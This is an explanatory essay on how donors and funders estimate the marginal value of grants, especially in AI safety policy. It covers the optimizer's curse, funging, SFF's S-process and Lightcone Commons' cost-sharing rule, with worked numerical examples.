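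The estimated value of an extra dollar can depend heavily on which costs are counted. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) gives simplified estimates for four grants, all from the global health and wellbeing side of the funder now called Coefficient Giving. One grant paid $320,000 for a trial of a cheap heart drug in tuberculosis patients. Staff valued success at $54 billion and gave it a 40% chance. They divided the expected benefit by $7 million, their guess at the cost of all the later trials and the rollout, and got about $3,000 of benefit per dollar. Dividing by their own $320,000 would have given $67,500, but it would have credited their grant with benefits that also depended on other people's spending. The same problem arises for a think tank that drafts an AI law, because other groups must campaign for the law and a regulator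 must enforce it.

### A break-even calculation for a shipping law

The same funder has applied this reasoning to a policy campaign. The Jones Act, a US law of 1920, bars foreign ships from carrying cargo between American ports. Balsa Research, a small group founded by Zvi Mowshowitz, campaigns for its repeal. Mowshowitz (2026) published Balsa's fundraising letter, which quotes a calculation by Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's global health and wellbeing teams must produce at least $1,000 of benefit for every dollar they spend. From this, Matthews concluded that they would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the Act ten years early.

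The total benefit behind this figure follows from the formula. At $1,000 per dollar, a grant of $1.7 million has to produce $1.7 billion of expected benefit. That is 1% of the benefit of certain success, which must therefore be $170 billion, or $17 billion for each of the ten years:

(0.01 × $170 billion) ÷ $1.7 million = 1,000

A dollar here means a dollar to someone who earns $50,000, so gains to richer people count for less. Open Philanthropy used a bar of about 2,000 in May 2025, and at that bar the same 1% chance would be worth only $850,000.

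A donor can also calculate how likely success must be for a grant to clear the bar. Balsa hopes to raise $650,000. If the estimate of $17 billion a year is right, that sum clears the bar if it adds at least 0.38 percentage points, or about one chance in 260, to the probability that repeal comes ten years early. The donor then only has to judge whether the true increase is likely to be above or below that. It may be a lot to expect of a two-person group, since opponents of the Act have failed for a century.

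Estimates of the annual benefit of repeal vary widely. A 2019 OECD study, cited in Truth on the Market's *Against the Jones Act* (2021), found that repeal would add $19 billion to $64 billion to domestic value added. EconoFact estimates the Act's extra shipping costs at $200 million a year. A passage quoted in the comments on *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920* puts the gain to consumers from cheaper fuel at $769 million a year. These figures count different things. If EconoFact's figure is taken as the whole benefit, Coefficient should pay $20,000 for the 1% chance. If the top of the OECD's range is used instead, it should pay $6.4 million.

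Still, economists know what they would need to measure, such as ship prices and the differences in fuel costs between ports. In March 2026 the US government suspended the Jones Act for petroleum products because of the war with Iran, which let Balsa observe the effects. Dozens of foreign tankers entered the domestic trade while every Jones Act ship stayed fully employed, which suggests that the Act had been suppressing a lot of useful trade.

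Nothing comparable exists for a law that makes AI companies report accidents. The law's annual benefit is the number of disasters it prevents in a year multiplied by the damage each would have done. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency, and no country has suspended such a law, which would have let researchers count the extra disasters. The value of passing it ten years early also depends on when dangerous systems arrive, since the law can't prevent a disaster that happens before it takes effect. It might even increase the risk, because companies could look less hard for faults they would have to report. The probability of success is the only input that is no harder to estimate for the AI campaign than for Balsa's, and it is a guess in both cases.

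### How rough inputs multiply

Multiplying several uncertain figures produces a result that is more uncertain than any of them. Another of Open Philanthropy's examples shows this in a field with good measurements. A project costing about $350,000 would test a handheld device for finding lead in paint and persuade governments to use it. Staff guessed that the method had a 50% chance of becoming an official reference, that paint causes 5% of lead exposure in poorer countries, that countries with 20% of the exposure would adopt the device, and that it would remove 32% of the leaded paint there. They multiplied the result by eight for the years gained, then gave the device's developers 10% of the credit and themselves 80% of that share. They arrived at about $6,500 of benefit per dollar.

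The staff also published ranges for most of their inputs. They found that the grant still cleared 2,000 when they set any single input to the pessimistic end of its range. But several guesses can be too optimistic at once. If all the inputs with ranges take their lowest values, except the market shares of large and small paint makers, the return drops to about $670. If the same inputs take their highest values, it rises to about $270,000, roughly 400 times as much. The range is this wide even though doctors can measure lead in a child's blood.

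The estimated value of an AI policy grant has a much wider range. Suppose a donor gives $500,000 to a think tank working for a national law on reporting AI accidents. The table gives low, middle and high guesses for each input. The calculation uses a value of $2.7 million for each death averted, the figure implied by Open Philanthropy's tuberculosis estimate, and leaves out injuries, economic damage and future generations.

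| Hypothetical grant of $500,000 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance that the law passes | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe without the law | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
| Share of that risk the law removes | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Deaths in the catastrophe | 1 million | 100 million | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths averted by the grant | 0.0001 | 20 | 800,000 |
| Benefit per dollar | $0.0005 | $108 | $4.3 million |

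The high answer is about eight billion times the low one, or nearly ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger. In the middle column the grant falls short of a bar of $1,000 by a factor of nine, and in the right-hand column it clears the same bar more than 4,000 times over. All four low guesses, or all four high ones, are unlikely to be right together. But the 90% range for the answer still spans about five orders of magnitude if the inputs are independent, each pair of low and high guesses has a 90% chance of containing the truth, and the errors form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

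Counting future generations would widen the range again. Many longtermists argue that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent future generations from existing. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) dispute the conclusion that reducing extinction risk must therefore be the top priority, and show that it is not well supported in standard models of population growth. A donor who disagrees with them could add several zeros to the figures in the right-hand column.

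The table is more useful for comparing two groups that want to prevent the same catastrophe. A donor can then leave out the catastrophe's probability and death toll, because both are the same for each group, and estimate only the rise in the chance of a law passing, the share of the risk that the law removes, and the cost. With the guesses in the table, this narrows the range of results from a factor of eight billion to a factor of 5,000. The donor can also use the break-even method. If the other middle guesses are right, the think tank would have to raise the law's chance of passing by about nine percentage points, rather than one, to reach a bar of $1,000. A donor who finds that implausible should either decline to give or explain which of the other guesses is too low.

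### Attempts to do it for AI safety

*‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* was a week-long attempt, taking about 20 hours, to imitate GiveWell by estimating the cost-effectiveness of extra donations to AI safety organisations. It started with more than 50 candidates. Dividing them into technical and governance groups seemed unnatural, so it separated "guarding", which means checking that AI models are safe before anyone uses them, from "robustness", which means making them safe in the first place. Policy advocacy counted as guarding. It then considered only robustness groups concerned with superintelligence and found 13, six of which were openly asking for donations.

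The author could not rank those six and gave no group a cost-effectiveness estimate. The main product was a typology, with suggestions for how Manifund could collect expert opinions. This is weak evidence that the task is impossible, since Founders Pledge spends far longer than 20 hours on a single recommendation. But it shows that someone who starts with the formula can spend all the available time deciding what to compare.

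The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and trains newcomers to the field, went much further in July 2023 by avoiding the question of what a catastrophe costs. Its models count research instead. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines the unit, the quality-adjusted research year or QARY, as 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist. The scientist must be of average ability for the machine-learning field, at peak productivity, still working in AI, and studying something as relevant as adversarial robustness, which is the ability of a model to resist inputs designed to fool it. Work that differs from this standard counts for more or less. For each participant in a programme, the model calculates:

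QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years

Here, *s* is a weight for the type of researcher and *a* is ability. The terms under the integral are hours worked, the relevance of the research, productivity, a discount for later work, and the probability that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

In the simplest worked case, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then do 58 years of relevant work that they would not otherwise have done. This gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, 11.6 in all, and 58 for every $1 million. The full models produced these results:

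| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (for high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Comparison: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Comparison: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

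The modellers estimate that the stipends are 72 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship, but much of each result comes from weights they chose. One scientist's year of work produces 84 QARYs because the modellers assumed that the funder would pick someone ten times as able as average, who would work on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. The modellers describe most of their inputs as first-pass guesses, and the Atlas organisers were too busy to check the inputs for their programme.

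The results are much more sensitive to some inputs than to others. The estimate for undergraduate stipends was 2,600 QARYs per $1 million before the modellers adjusted for ability and relevance, 18,000 afterwards, and 340 once they had also allowed for productivity, people leaving the field and the lower value of later research. They assumed that research loses 20% of its value for every year it is delayed. Changing that rate greatly changes all the totals but mostly not the ranking, except that the university group comes first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones. Relevance is a bigger problem, because switching between two plausible opinions about which research matters can change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold. It can also change the ranking if the opinions differ on which programmes lead to the relevant research.

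In the model for programmes aimed at professionals, the highest score went to a social event at a machine-learning conference. The event cost $5,200 and scored 29,000 QARYs per $1 million because the modellers assumed that a few hundred guests each made a very small change to their later research. They did not conclude that the Center should run only social events, and they noted that such events are hard to scale up. A more basic problem for donors interested in governance is that QARYs measure only technical research, so a think tank would score close to zero even if it improved many laws.

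In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities tried to compare AI safety with global health and animal welfare on one scale. Its cross-cause model estimates the years of healthy life gained per $1,000. Users enter a range of possible values for each input. Using the Monte Carlo method, the software picks a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this 150,000 times. It also randomly selects whether a project succeeds, fails or backfires. The default settings for AI projects include a real chance that the project makes the danger worse.

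In most simulation runs, a project to prevent extinction changes nothing, because there is no catastrophe anyway or because the project fails to stop it. In a few runs, it saves an enormous future population. When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, the average over 150,000 runs was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and it stabilized only after billions of runs, because a handful of extreme results determine the average. A result that occurs once in a million runs has only about a one in seven chance of appearing in 150,000.

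More computing power would solve that problem, but it would not improve the ranges. The inputs that matter most are how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space, and Rethink Priorities says both are radically uncertain. It also assumed that the inputs are independent. If projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest, the expected value of preventing extinction could become massively negative.

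### The 2026 successor

Rethink Priorities now uses a newer model to allocate donations. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* describes a fund, launched in May 2026, that divides donations among eight other funds. The one for AI is Longview's Frontier AI Fund. The announcement also describes Donor Compass, a quiz that produces an allocation from the user's own beliefs. *Cross-Cause Fund*, an account of the first payout, reports that the model had been used to direct more than $700,000 by then.

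The new model comes closer to estimating what an extra dollar does. It allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, and a fund's estimated cost-effectiveness falls each time it receives a share. Users can also give less weight to the far future. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes sceptical settings that limit the influence of a few extremely high results by marking down, for example, those in the top 2.5% of a fund's simulations. The organisation accepts that 2.5% is a judgement call and that another threshold would have changed the allocation.

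The AI inputs are still guesses. According to the same page, small changes in the share of total extinction risk attributed to AI, rather than to biology or nuclear weapons, can shift large parts of the allocation. It also lists the effect of any project on these risks as uncertain, and it leaves funging out of the model for lack of data. The grants are largely private. Longview Philanthropy reports that its *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million in its first nine months, but it offers the full report only to prospective large donors. Rethink Priorities estimates a fund's value from the kinds of work it expects the fund to support, so the result may help a donor choose between AI and malaria but not between two think tanks.

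Estimates for the next dollar are scarce even where data are better. A reader asked why the figures for The Humane League, which campaigns against cages for hens, used the group's average results. A staff member agreed that the marginal figure was the important one, but had found only averages of past spending. They had cut one of the two estimates by 70% to allow for this, and called that a rough guess.

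### Why the best-looking charity tends to disappoint

Suppose an evaluator makes an estimate for every group on a list, each as likely to be too high as too low, and recommends the group with the highest one. That estimate will probably be too high, because the group came top partly for being good and partly because its estimate happened to err upwards. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

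*Optimizer's curse*, a reference entry, quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. This gap grows with the number of options. With 50 worthless options, roughly the number of groups in the one-week trial, the highest estimate would average about 2.2. The gap shrinks when the options' true values differ a lot, and this remained true after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulations.

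The curse also biases selection towards the options that evaluators know least about. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charitable projects whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million. Half were "grounded", with estimates typically off by 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with estimates typically off by 200. The speculative projects were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects and funding the grounded one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives.

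The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, which is what the evaluator would have expected before looking at the evidence:

Adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true effects)²)

In titotal's example, the prior is zero. For grounded projects, α is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For speculative projects, α is 1 ÷ (1 + 2²) = 0.2, so the same estimate becomes 50. A speculative project needs an estimate of 1,000 lives to tie with a grounded one at 250. With this kind of correction, which Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism", the simulated evaluator chose correctly about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

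AI policy looks speculative, but because α depends on the ratio of the two spreads, this justifies a heavy markdown only if the true effects of policy grants don't also vary enormously. Supporters of hits-based giving believe they do. If they vary four times as much as those of grounded projects, α goes back up to 0.8. Nobody can check this without a list of AI policy grants and their true effects, which doesn't exist.

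The result also depends on whether the bell curve describes the benefit itself or its logarithm. If α is 0.2 and the prior is zero, the formula reduces the hypothetical grant's high estimate of $4.3 million of benefit per dollar to about $860,000. If the bell curve instead applies to the logarithm, which is arguably more natural for figures that span ten orders of magnitude, and the prior is one dollar of benefit per dollar, the median estimate falls to about $21. The donor's decision would then depend on a choice of distribution that the evidence can't settle.

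GiveWell does not make a general correction for this problem, and argues that its close scrutiny of programmes already reduces it. But it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the result depends almost entirely on one experiment. Evaluators of AI governance groups don't have even one experiment, and most do not calculate at all. They still face the problem because, as titotal points out, ranking by gut feeling also relies on a noisy estimate, and probably a noisier one. Founders Pledge and Mowshowitz both choose from many candidates, so they should expect their favourites to be somewhat worse than they look.

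### Are rough numbers better than none?

The main argument for modelling, which Rethink Priorities gives in its announcement of the new fund, is that anyone who divides money between causes is already making assumptions about risk, the future and what works. There is little reason to think that people weigh these more accurately in their heads than in a written model. A written model also lets others find the assumption they reject and see how much difference it makes, whereas they can only agree or disagree with an ordinary recommendation as a whole. When the Center for AI Safety published its models, readers questioned individual parameters within days or months.

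A reader of Rethink Priorities' announcement was less confident about this openness, because the model may involve hundreds of subjective decisions and a team with strong prior opinions could push many of them slightly in the same direction without noticing. The organisation's chief executive agreed that nobody in the field is unbiased, and replied that critics could inspect the inputs and object to particular ones. That is a fair reply to someone with plenty of time, but a donor who takes a five-minute quiz and receives percentages for eight funds is unlikely to inspect the inputs.

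People who know these estimates well have doubts about them too. *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) was written by someone who was in charge of GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of two and a half years and came to believe that the methods used across effective altruism had serious problems that few people appreciated. The optimizer's curse is the tendency for the option with the highest estimated value to be overestimated. A comment on the paper argues that the curse does the most damage when some estimates are much less reliable than others, and that the value of AI safety research is far less certain than the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash. The right correction would help, but nobody knows what it is, and guessing at the spread of errors introduces new ones.

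GiveWell treats cost-effectiveness as its most important input but never the only one, according to a comment on *The best cause will disappoint you*. Open Philanthropy says its staff likewise weigh their rough calculations alongside a grantee's leadership, its record and benefits that are hard to quantify. More than a year after making the tuberculosis grant, staff thought they should have assumed it would bring the treatment forward by about three years rather than one. An estimate of 6,500 can still be useful against a bar of 2,000 when a guess behind it is wrong by a factor of three. An error of that size would make almost no difference to the AI grant in the table, where the guesses about the death toll alone differ by a factor of 8,000.

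This suggests using the formula for AI policy mainly to compare groups with the same aim and to work out what a donor would have to believe. The donor with $50,000 could ask the think tank and the state campaign how much each expects to change the chance of its law passing, and what share of the risk the law would remove. If the campaign's answers are 100 times as high as the think tank's, the difference is worth investigating, though the first explanation to suspect is an error in the campaign's favour.

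## Would someone else have paid, and how do funders share the cost?

Suppose the donor with $50,000 concludes that the think tank would do more good with an extra dollar than the campaign would. The think tank could still be the worse place to give because of funging, where one funder's gift displaces another's. If a foundation would have covered the think tank's shortfall anyway, the value of the gift depends on what the foundation does with the money it saves.

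Often a gift displaces other money only in part. If f is the fraction displaced, then:

Value per dollar given = (1 − f) × A + f × B

A is the good that the organisation does with an extra dollar, and B is the good done by whatever the displaced money then funds. Suppose the donor rates the think tank at 10 points per dollar and the campaign at 7. Nobody else will fund the campaign, but for every dollar the donor gives the think tank, a foundation will give it 60 cents less. The first term is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the rest depends on B:

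| What the foundation does with the freed money | B | Value of a dollar given to the think tank |
|---|---|---|
| Funds a project that does harm | −5 | 1 |
| Leaves it in the bank indefinitely | 0 | 4 |
| Funds a weaker group | 4 | 6.4 |
| Funds an equally good group | 10 | 10 |
| Funds a better group | 12 | 11.2 |

The campaign is the better choice whenever B is below 5. When B equals A, displacement is harmless, however large f is. A careful funder tries to keep the two roughly equal by giving to each group until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. A donor who shares that funder's judgement has little reason to worry about displacement. A donor who thinks the funder has poor judgement, as Dickens does of Coefficient Giving's AI policy work, has a lot of reason to worry. If f is 1, that donor has in effect given the money to the funder they distrust.

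The fraction can also be negative. If a foundation truly matches gifts one for one, each dollar brings in another, so f is −1 and the formula becomes 2A − B. With A at 10 and B at 4, the gift is worth 16 points per dollar rather than 20, because the foundation's dollar would otherwise have produced 4 points elsewhere. If the foundation would have paid the think tank anyway, f is zero and the match adds nothing.

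### Estimating room for more funding

Nobody can observe f directly, so evaluators look at room for more funding instead. The organisation estimates how much money it could use well, and it benefits if the estimate is high. Its expected income depends on other funders, some of whom may be waiting to see what everyone else gives.

The answer also goes out of date quickly. Mowshowitz thought METR needed no more money in 2024, but by that December an adviser to another fund had pointed out that METR's spending on computing was growing very fast. In May 2026, a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by a Coefficient grantmaker, said METR was one of five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. The commenter asked why such gaps existed if Coefficient had so much to give. Other readers pointed out that Coefficient had funded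 almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

The grantmaker gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient rates highly may still be short of money, and how much a gift displaces other funding depends on the reason. Some groups want a wider range of funders, so Coefficient leaves part of their budget for others, and a gift displaces little. Some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's bar. A gift to them also displaces little, though the donor is relying on Coefficient being wrong about what an extra dollar would do. Others have found new uses for money since their last grant, and Coefficient can't investigate them again every few months. A gift adds to their funding at first, but may reduce their next renewal. The rest are waiting for Coefficient's staff to reach them. Coefficient will probably fund these groups eventually, so a gift mostly gets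 them the money sooner.

The grantmaker also mentioned a fifth possibility, that Coefficient may have approved a large grant the donor hasn't heard about. A donor can at least ask the organisation which of these applies before giving, since it should know whether it has an application pending.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a more systematic method. After its 2025 round, it simulated what its evaluators would have done with another $5 million or $15 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the results:

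| Organisation | Share of an extra $5 million | Share of an extra $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio (biosecurity) | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| FAR.AI | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| METR | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $120,000 | $420,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $110,000 | $290,000 |

These figures are more useful to a donor than an organisation's own target because they show where informed people would put the next dollar after comparing the alternatives. SecureBio looks like a good choice for the first few hundred thousand dollars, and METR for larger sums. But part of that difference may come from the method, since SFF used a different rule to divide the last $10 million. Evaluators also think less carefully about money they don't expect to have. The lists also reflect a single point in time, so if twenty donors respond to the same gap, most will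 give after it has been filled.

### What a dominant funder leaves unfunded

When one funder supplies most of the money, the groups it likes have little need of small donors, while the groups it won't support may have few other sources of funding. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd (2024) argued that this second group's lack of funding had become an opportunity for donors. 80,000 Hours republished the piece in January 2025. Benjamin Todd had just served as an SFF evaluator and was the adviser who had noticed METR's computing costs.

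Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's grants, had decided to leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Todd listed four kinds of work that it had stopped funding:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- research on problems that would remain even if AI did what people wanted, such as whether AI systems can have experiences
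- organisations in the rationality community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong
- outreach to high school students

Other groups got less money than they could use, for different reasons. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Coefficient had too few staff to find every new group that needed less than $250,000.

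Todd guessed that organisations in the neglected categories could reach only about 25% of the philanthropic money in the field. He estimated that in SFF's 2024 round they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. If he was right, a neglected group that just missed getting funded was 1.5 to 3 times as good a use of money as a group elsewhere that just got funded. Richard Ngo, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that the argument had convinced him to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares to donate sooner.

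Both of Todd's figures are one evaluator's guesses after one round. They also rely on SFF's evaluators to judge quality, and Good Ventures may have had good reasons to stop funding some of these groups. A gift to a neglected group can still displace other funding. If MIRI depends on SFF, a gift to MIRI may displace money from SFF's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, instead of from Good Ventures.

SFF covered part of the gap the next year. Its 2025 round recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, together about 11% of the total. Todd would have liked SecureBio to receive $1 million in 2024, but it got $250,000. In 2025 it got $754,000, and SFF's simulation still ranked it first for additional funding.

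By 2026 the field had much more money. Coefficient Giving expected to commit about six times as much to AI safety as in 2024, and Berger reported that the money it directs from donors other than Good Ventures had more than doubled in 2025. Todd had predicted that the most pressing gaps would be better covered within a couple of years, and this seems right for groups Coefficient likes. Coefficient says staff time, rather than money, is now the main limit on its work. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. In one case it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million. As Coefficient gets faster, a group gains less time when a small donor funds it first.

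Coefficient still expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones, and its account of the expansion mentions none of Todd's four categories. Some of Moskovitz's money could reach groups that Coefficient passes over, because evaluators outside Coefficient recommend the grants he funds through SFF and Lightcone Commons. But Mowshowitz, who evaluated applications for SFF's 2026 round, would have been happy for his choices to receive vastly more than the round had to give. The best remaining opportunities for a donor with $50,000 are probably groups too small, too new or too politically awkward for Coefficient, and these are also the hardest to check.

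### The S-process, step by step

Several funders who like the same group can each hold back in the hope that another will pay. SFF's S-process deals with this by putting everyone's judgements into one calculation. The "S" stands for simulation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and its pages for other rounds describe the following steps:

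1. An applicant asks for a speculation grant, an early payment that a trusted individual can approve without waiting for the round. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one.
2. Each evaluator, whom SFF calls a recommender, draws a curve for each organisation they assess. The curve gives the value of the next dollar at every level of funding, and it normally falls as the organisation's most urgent needs are met.
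3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements, using approval voting to decide which topics to take first, and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, which give the value of letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. Software combines the two sets of curves and simulates where the money would go.
6. The funder makes any final adjustments and pays the grants.

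Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes the allocation as people taking turns to give to the best opportunity they have left. A small example shows how this works. Ana and Ben each have $150,000, and they give $50,000 at a time. They value each successive $50,000 to three organisations, in points per dollar, as follows:

| Funder and organisation | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
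|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: think tank | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ana: training programme | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Ana: campaign | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben: think tank | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben: training programme | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben: campaign | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Ana goes first and gives $50,000 to the think tank, a grant she values at 10. Another $50,000 to the think tank is now worth only 5 to Ben, so he gives to the campaign, which he values at 8. In the second round, Ana gives to the training programme (7) and Ben gives to the campaign again (6). In the third, Ana gives to the think tank again (6) and Ben gives his last $50,000 to the campaign (3). The think tank ends up with $100,000, the campaign with $150,000 and the training programme with $50,000.

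Ben valued the think tank more than anything else, but Ana paid for all of it. If Ben goes first instead, he pays for the think tank's first $50,000, and each organisation ends up with $100,000. Going second therefore gets a funder's own favourite an extra $50,000. If Ana and Ben gave a dollar at a time, the order would not matter, and they would split the think tank's first $50,000 evenly. Ana would still pay for the second $50,000 alone, because it is higher on her list than on Ben's.

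If Ben exaggerated by multiplying all his scores by ten, his money would go to the same places, because the calculation compares his scores only with one another.

### What SFF's rounds have funded

In the 2025 round, the weights that Tallinn gave the recommenders greatly affected the results. SFF ran a main panel, a fairness panel and a freedom panel, and set aside $2 million to $4 million for each of the latter two. The fairness panel directed $1.8 million and the freedom panel $14 million, almost as much as the main panel's $15 million. SFF also allocated $3.6 million through a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves with equal influence.

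The process lets a few enthusiastic recommenders fund a group that doesn't interest their colleagues. Of the money recommended for MIRI, 97% came from the freedom panel and none came from the fairness panel or the simulated average. By contrast, the largest share of the money for the Centre for the Governance of AI, $431,000 of $756,000, came from the average, which suggests that many recommenders moderately liked it. A committee that voted on each grant would probably have favoured a group with broad, moderate support.

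The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* compares the early rounds with the sums that SFF had told applicants to expect. With the later rounds added, the record looks like this:

| Year | SFF's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | $1m–$2m | $2.0m |
| 2020 | $3.3m–$4.5m | $5.4m |
| 2021 | $17m–$22m | $19.4m |
| 2022 | $13m–$18m | $18.1m |
| 2023 | $19m–$31m | $42.3m |
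| 2024 | $6m–$19m | $24.0m |
| 2025 | $10m–$20m | $34.9m |
| 2026 (main round only) | $14m–$28m | about $63m |

The 2023 total includes $9.6 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. In every year except 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reached or passed the top of its estimate, sometimes by a wide margin. In 2026, Tallinn's share of the main round alone would have been enough to do so. Anyone who used SFF's estimates to work out how much money organisations would still need would have counted gaps that SFF then filled. SFF also planned three smaller rounds for 2026, of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

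Speculation grants can be too generous. The Secure AI Project, for example, had received $520,000 before the 2025 round, but the recommenders in that round thought it should have $383,000. Across all organisations, the excess came to $590,000, less than 2% of the round. This seems a modest price for letting groups start months earlier, since a full round takes six to eight months.

About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations were matching pledges, which SFF pays only if other donors give too. SFF wanted its grantees to depend on it less, and its software raised the scores of applicants who accepted a pledge, to reflect the outside money the pledge would bring in. Applicants could exploit this more easily than any other part of the process. A group that expects $500,000 from loyal supporters can ask for a pledge, get the higher score and then meet the match with money it would have received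 anyway.

Matching can also lead to double counting. When SFF pledges a dollar against a donor's dollar, each may claim credit for $2, so $2 of funding produces $4 of credit. A commenter on the Lightcone Commons announcement, whose organisation had received an SFF pledge, said that much matching does not really bring in new money. SFF kept the pledges in 2026, but Lightcone Commons gives them no special treatment, so its evaluators have to judge whether a match would change what anyone gives.

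### Sharing the bill at Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains the problem by comparing charity with business. Investors want to be first into a promising company because they get the most equity for their money, whereas donors want to be last because whatever others pay for leaves them more to spend on things only they care about. Ben has this advantage in the example because he goes second.

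The platform builds on the S-process but has an explicit rule for sharing costs. Each funder ranks what they would fund if they were the only donor, and states how much they would give each item before moving to the next. The list can include evaluators as well as organisations. When two funders want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving away in the round. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, gives an example in which one funder would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. If their budgets are $1 million and $3 million respectively, the first pays $25,000 in total and the second pays $125,000.

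Under this rule, Ana and Ben each pay half of the think tank's $100,000. That leaves Ana $100,000 for the training programme and Ben $100,000 for the campaign. Since neither gives before the other, there is no advantage in waiting.

Ben can still gain by lying. If he leaves the think tank off his list, Ana pays for all of it, and he can give his whole $150,000 to the campaign. He can also gain from a smaller lie, by lowering only his score for the think tank's second $50,000 from 5 to 2, which puts it below the campaign's third $50,000. Ana alone then pays for that $50,000. The think tank still gets $100,000, but $25,000 moves from her training programme to his campaign.

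Habryka and his colleagues say the rule is imperfect but good enough. Mowshowitz agrees that people can game it to some extent, but thinks they can't do so without being obvious, and says SFF has been unusually good at shutting out those who try. By default, every funder and evaluator on the platform can see everyone else's list. When one funder changes their list or budget, the others may respond, and the round ends only when all of them approve the result. If they keep responding to each other without reaching agreement, Habryka can impose a compromise or remove someone. Funders then have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons permanently bars anyone who doesn't.

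These safeguards should catch a funder who praises the think tank for weeks and then omits it. They are much less likely to catch a change from 5 to 2, since nobody else knows what Ben really thinks. Reputation worked at SFF among a small circle of people who met repeatedly and were mostly directing one man's money. It may work less well with dozens of new donors, each with their own money at stake.

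Evaluators receive a share of the platform's fee equal to 2% of the money that funders direct through them, or up to $400,000 on a $20 million round. In return, Habryka asks for at least 40 to 50 hours of work at the start and 20 to 30 hours in each later round. Evaluators may specialise, whereas SFF's recommenders had to familiarise themselves with more than 200 applications in 2026. The fee rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust and doesn't depend on whether the grants succeed. Lightcone Commons relies on funders to judge whether evaluators deserve that trust by reading their evaluations and watching them debate, which Habryka suggests should take a newcomer about ten hours.

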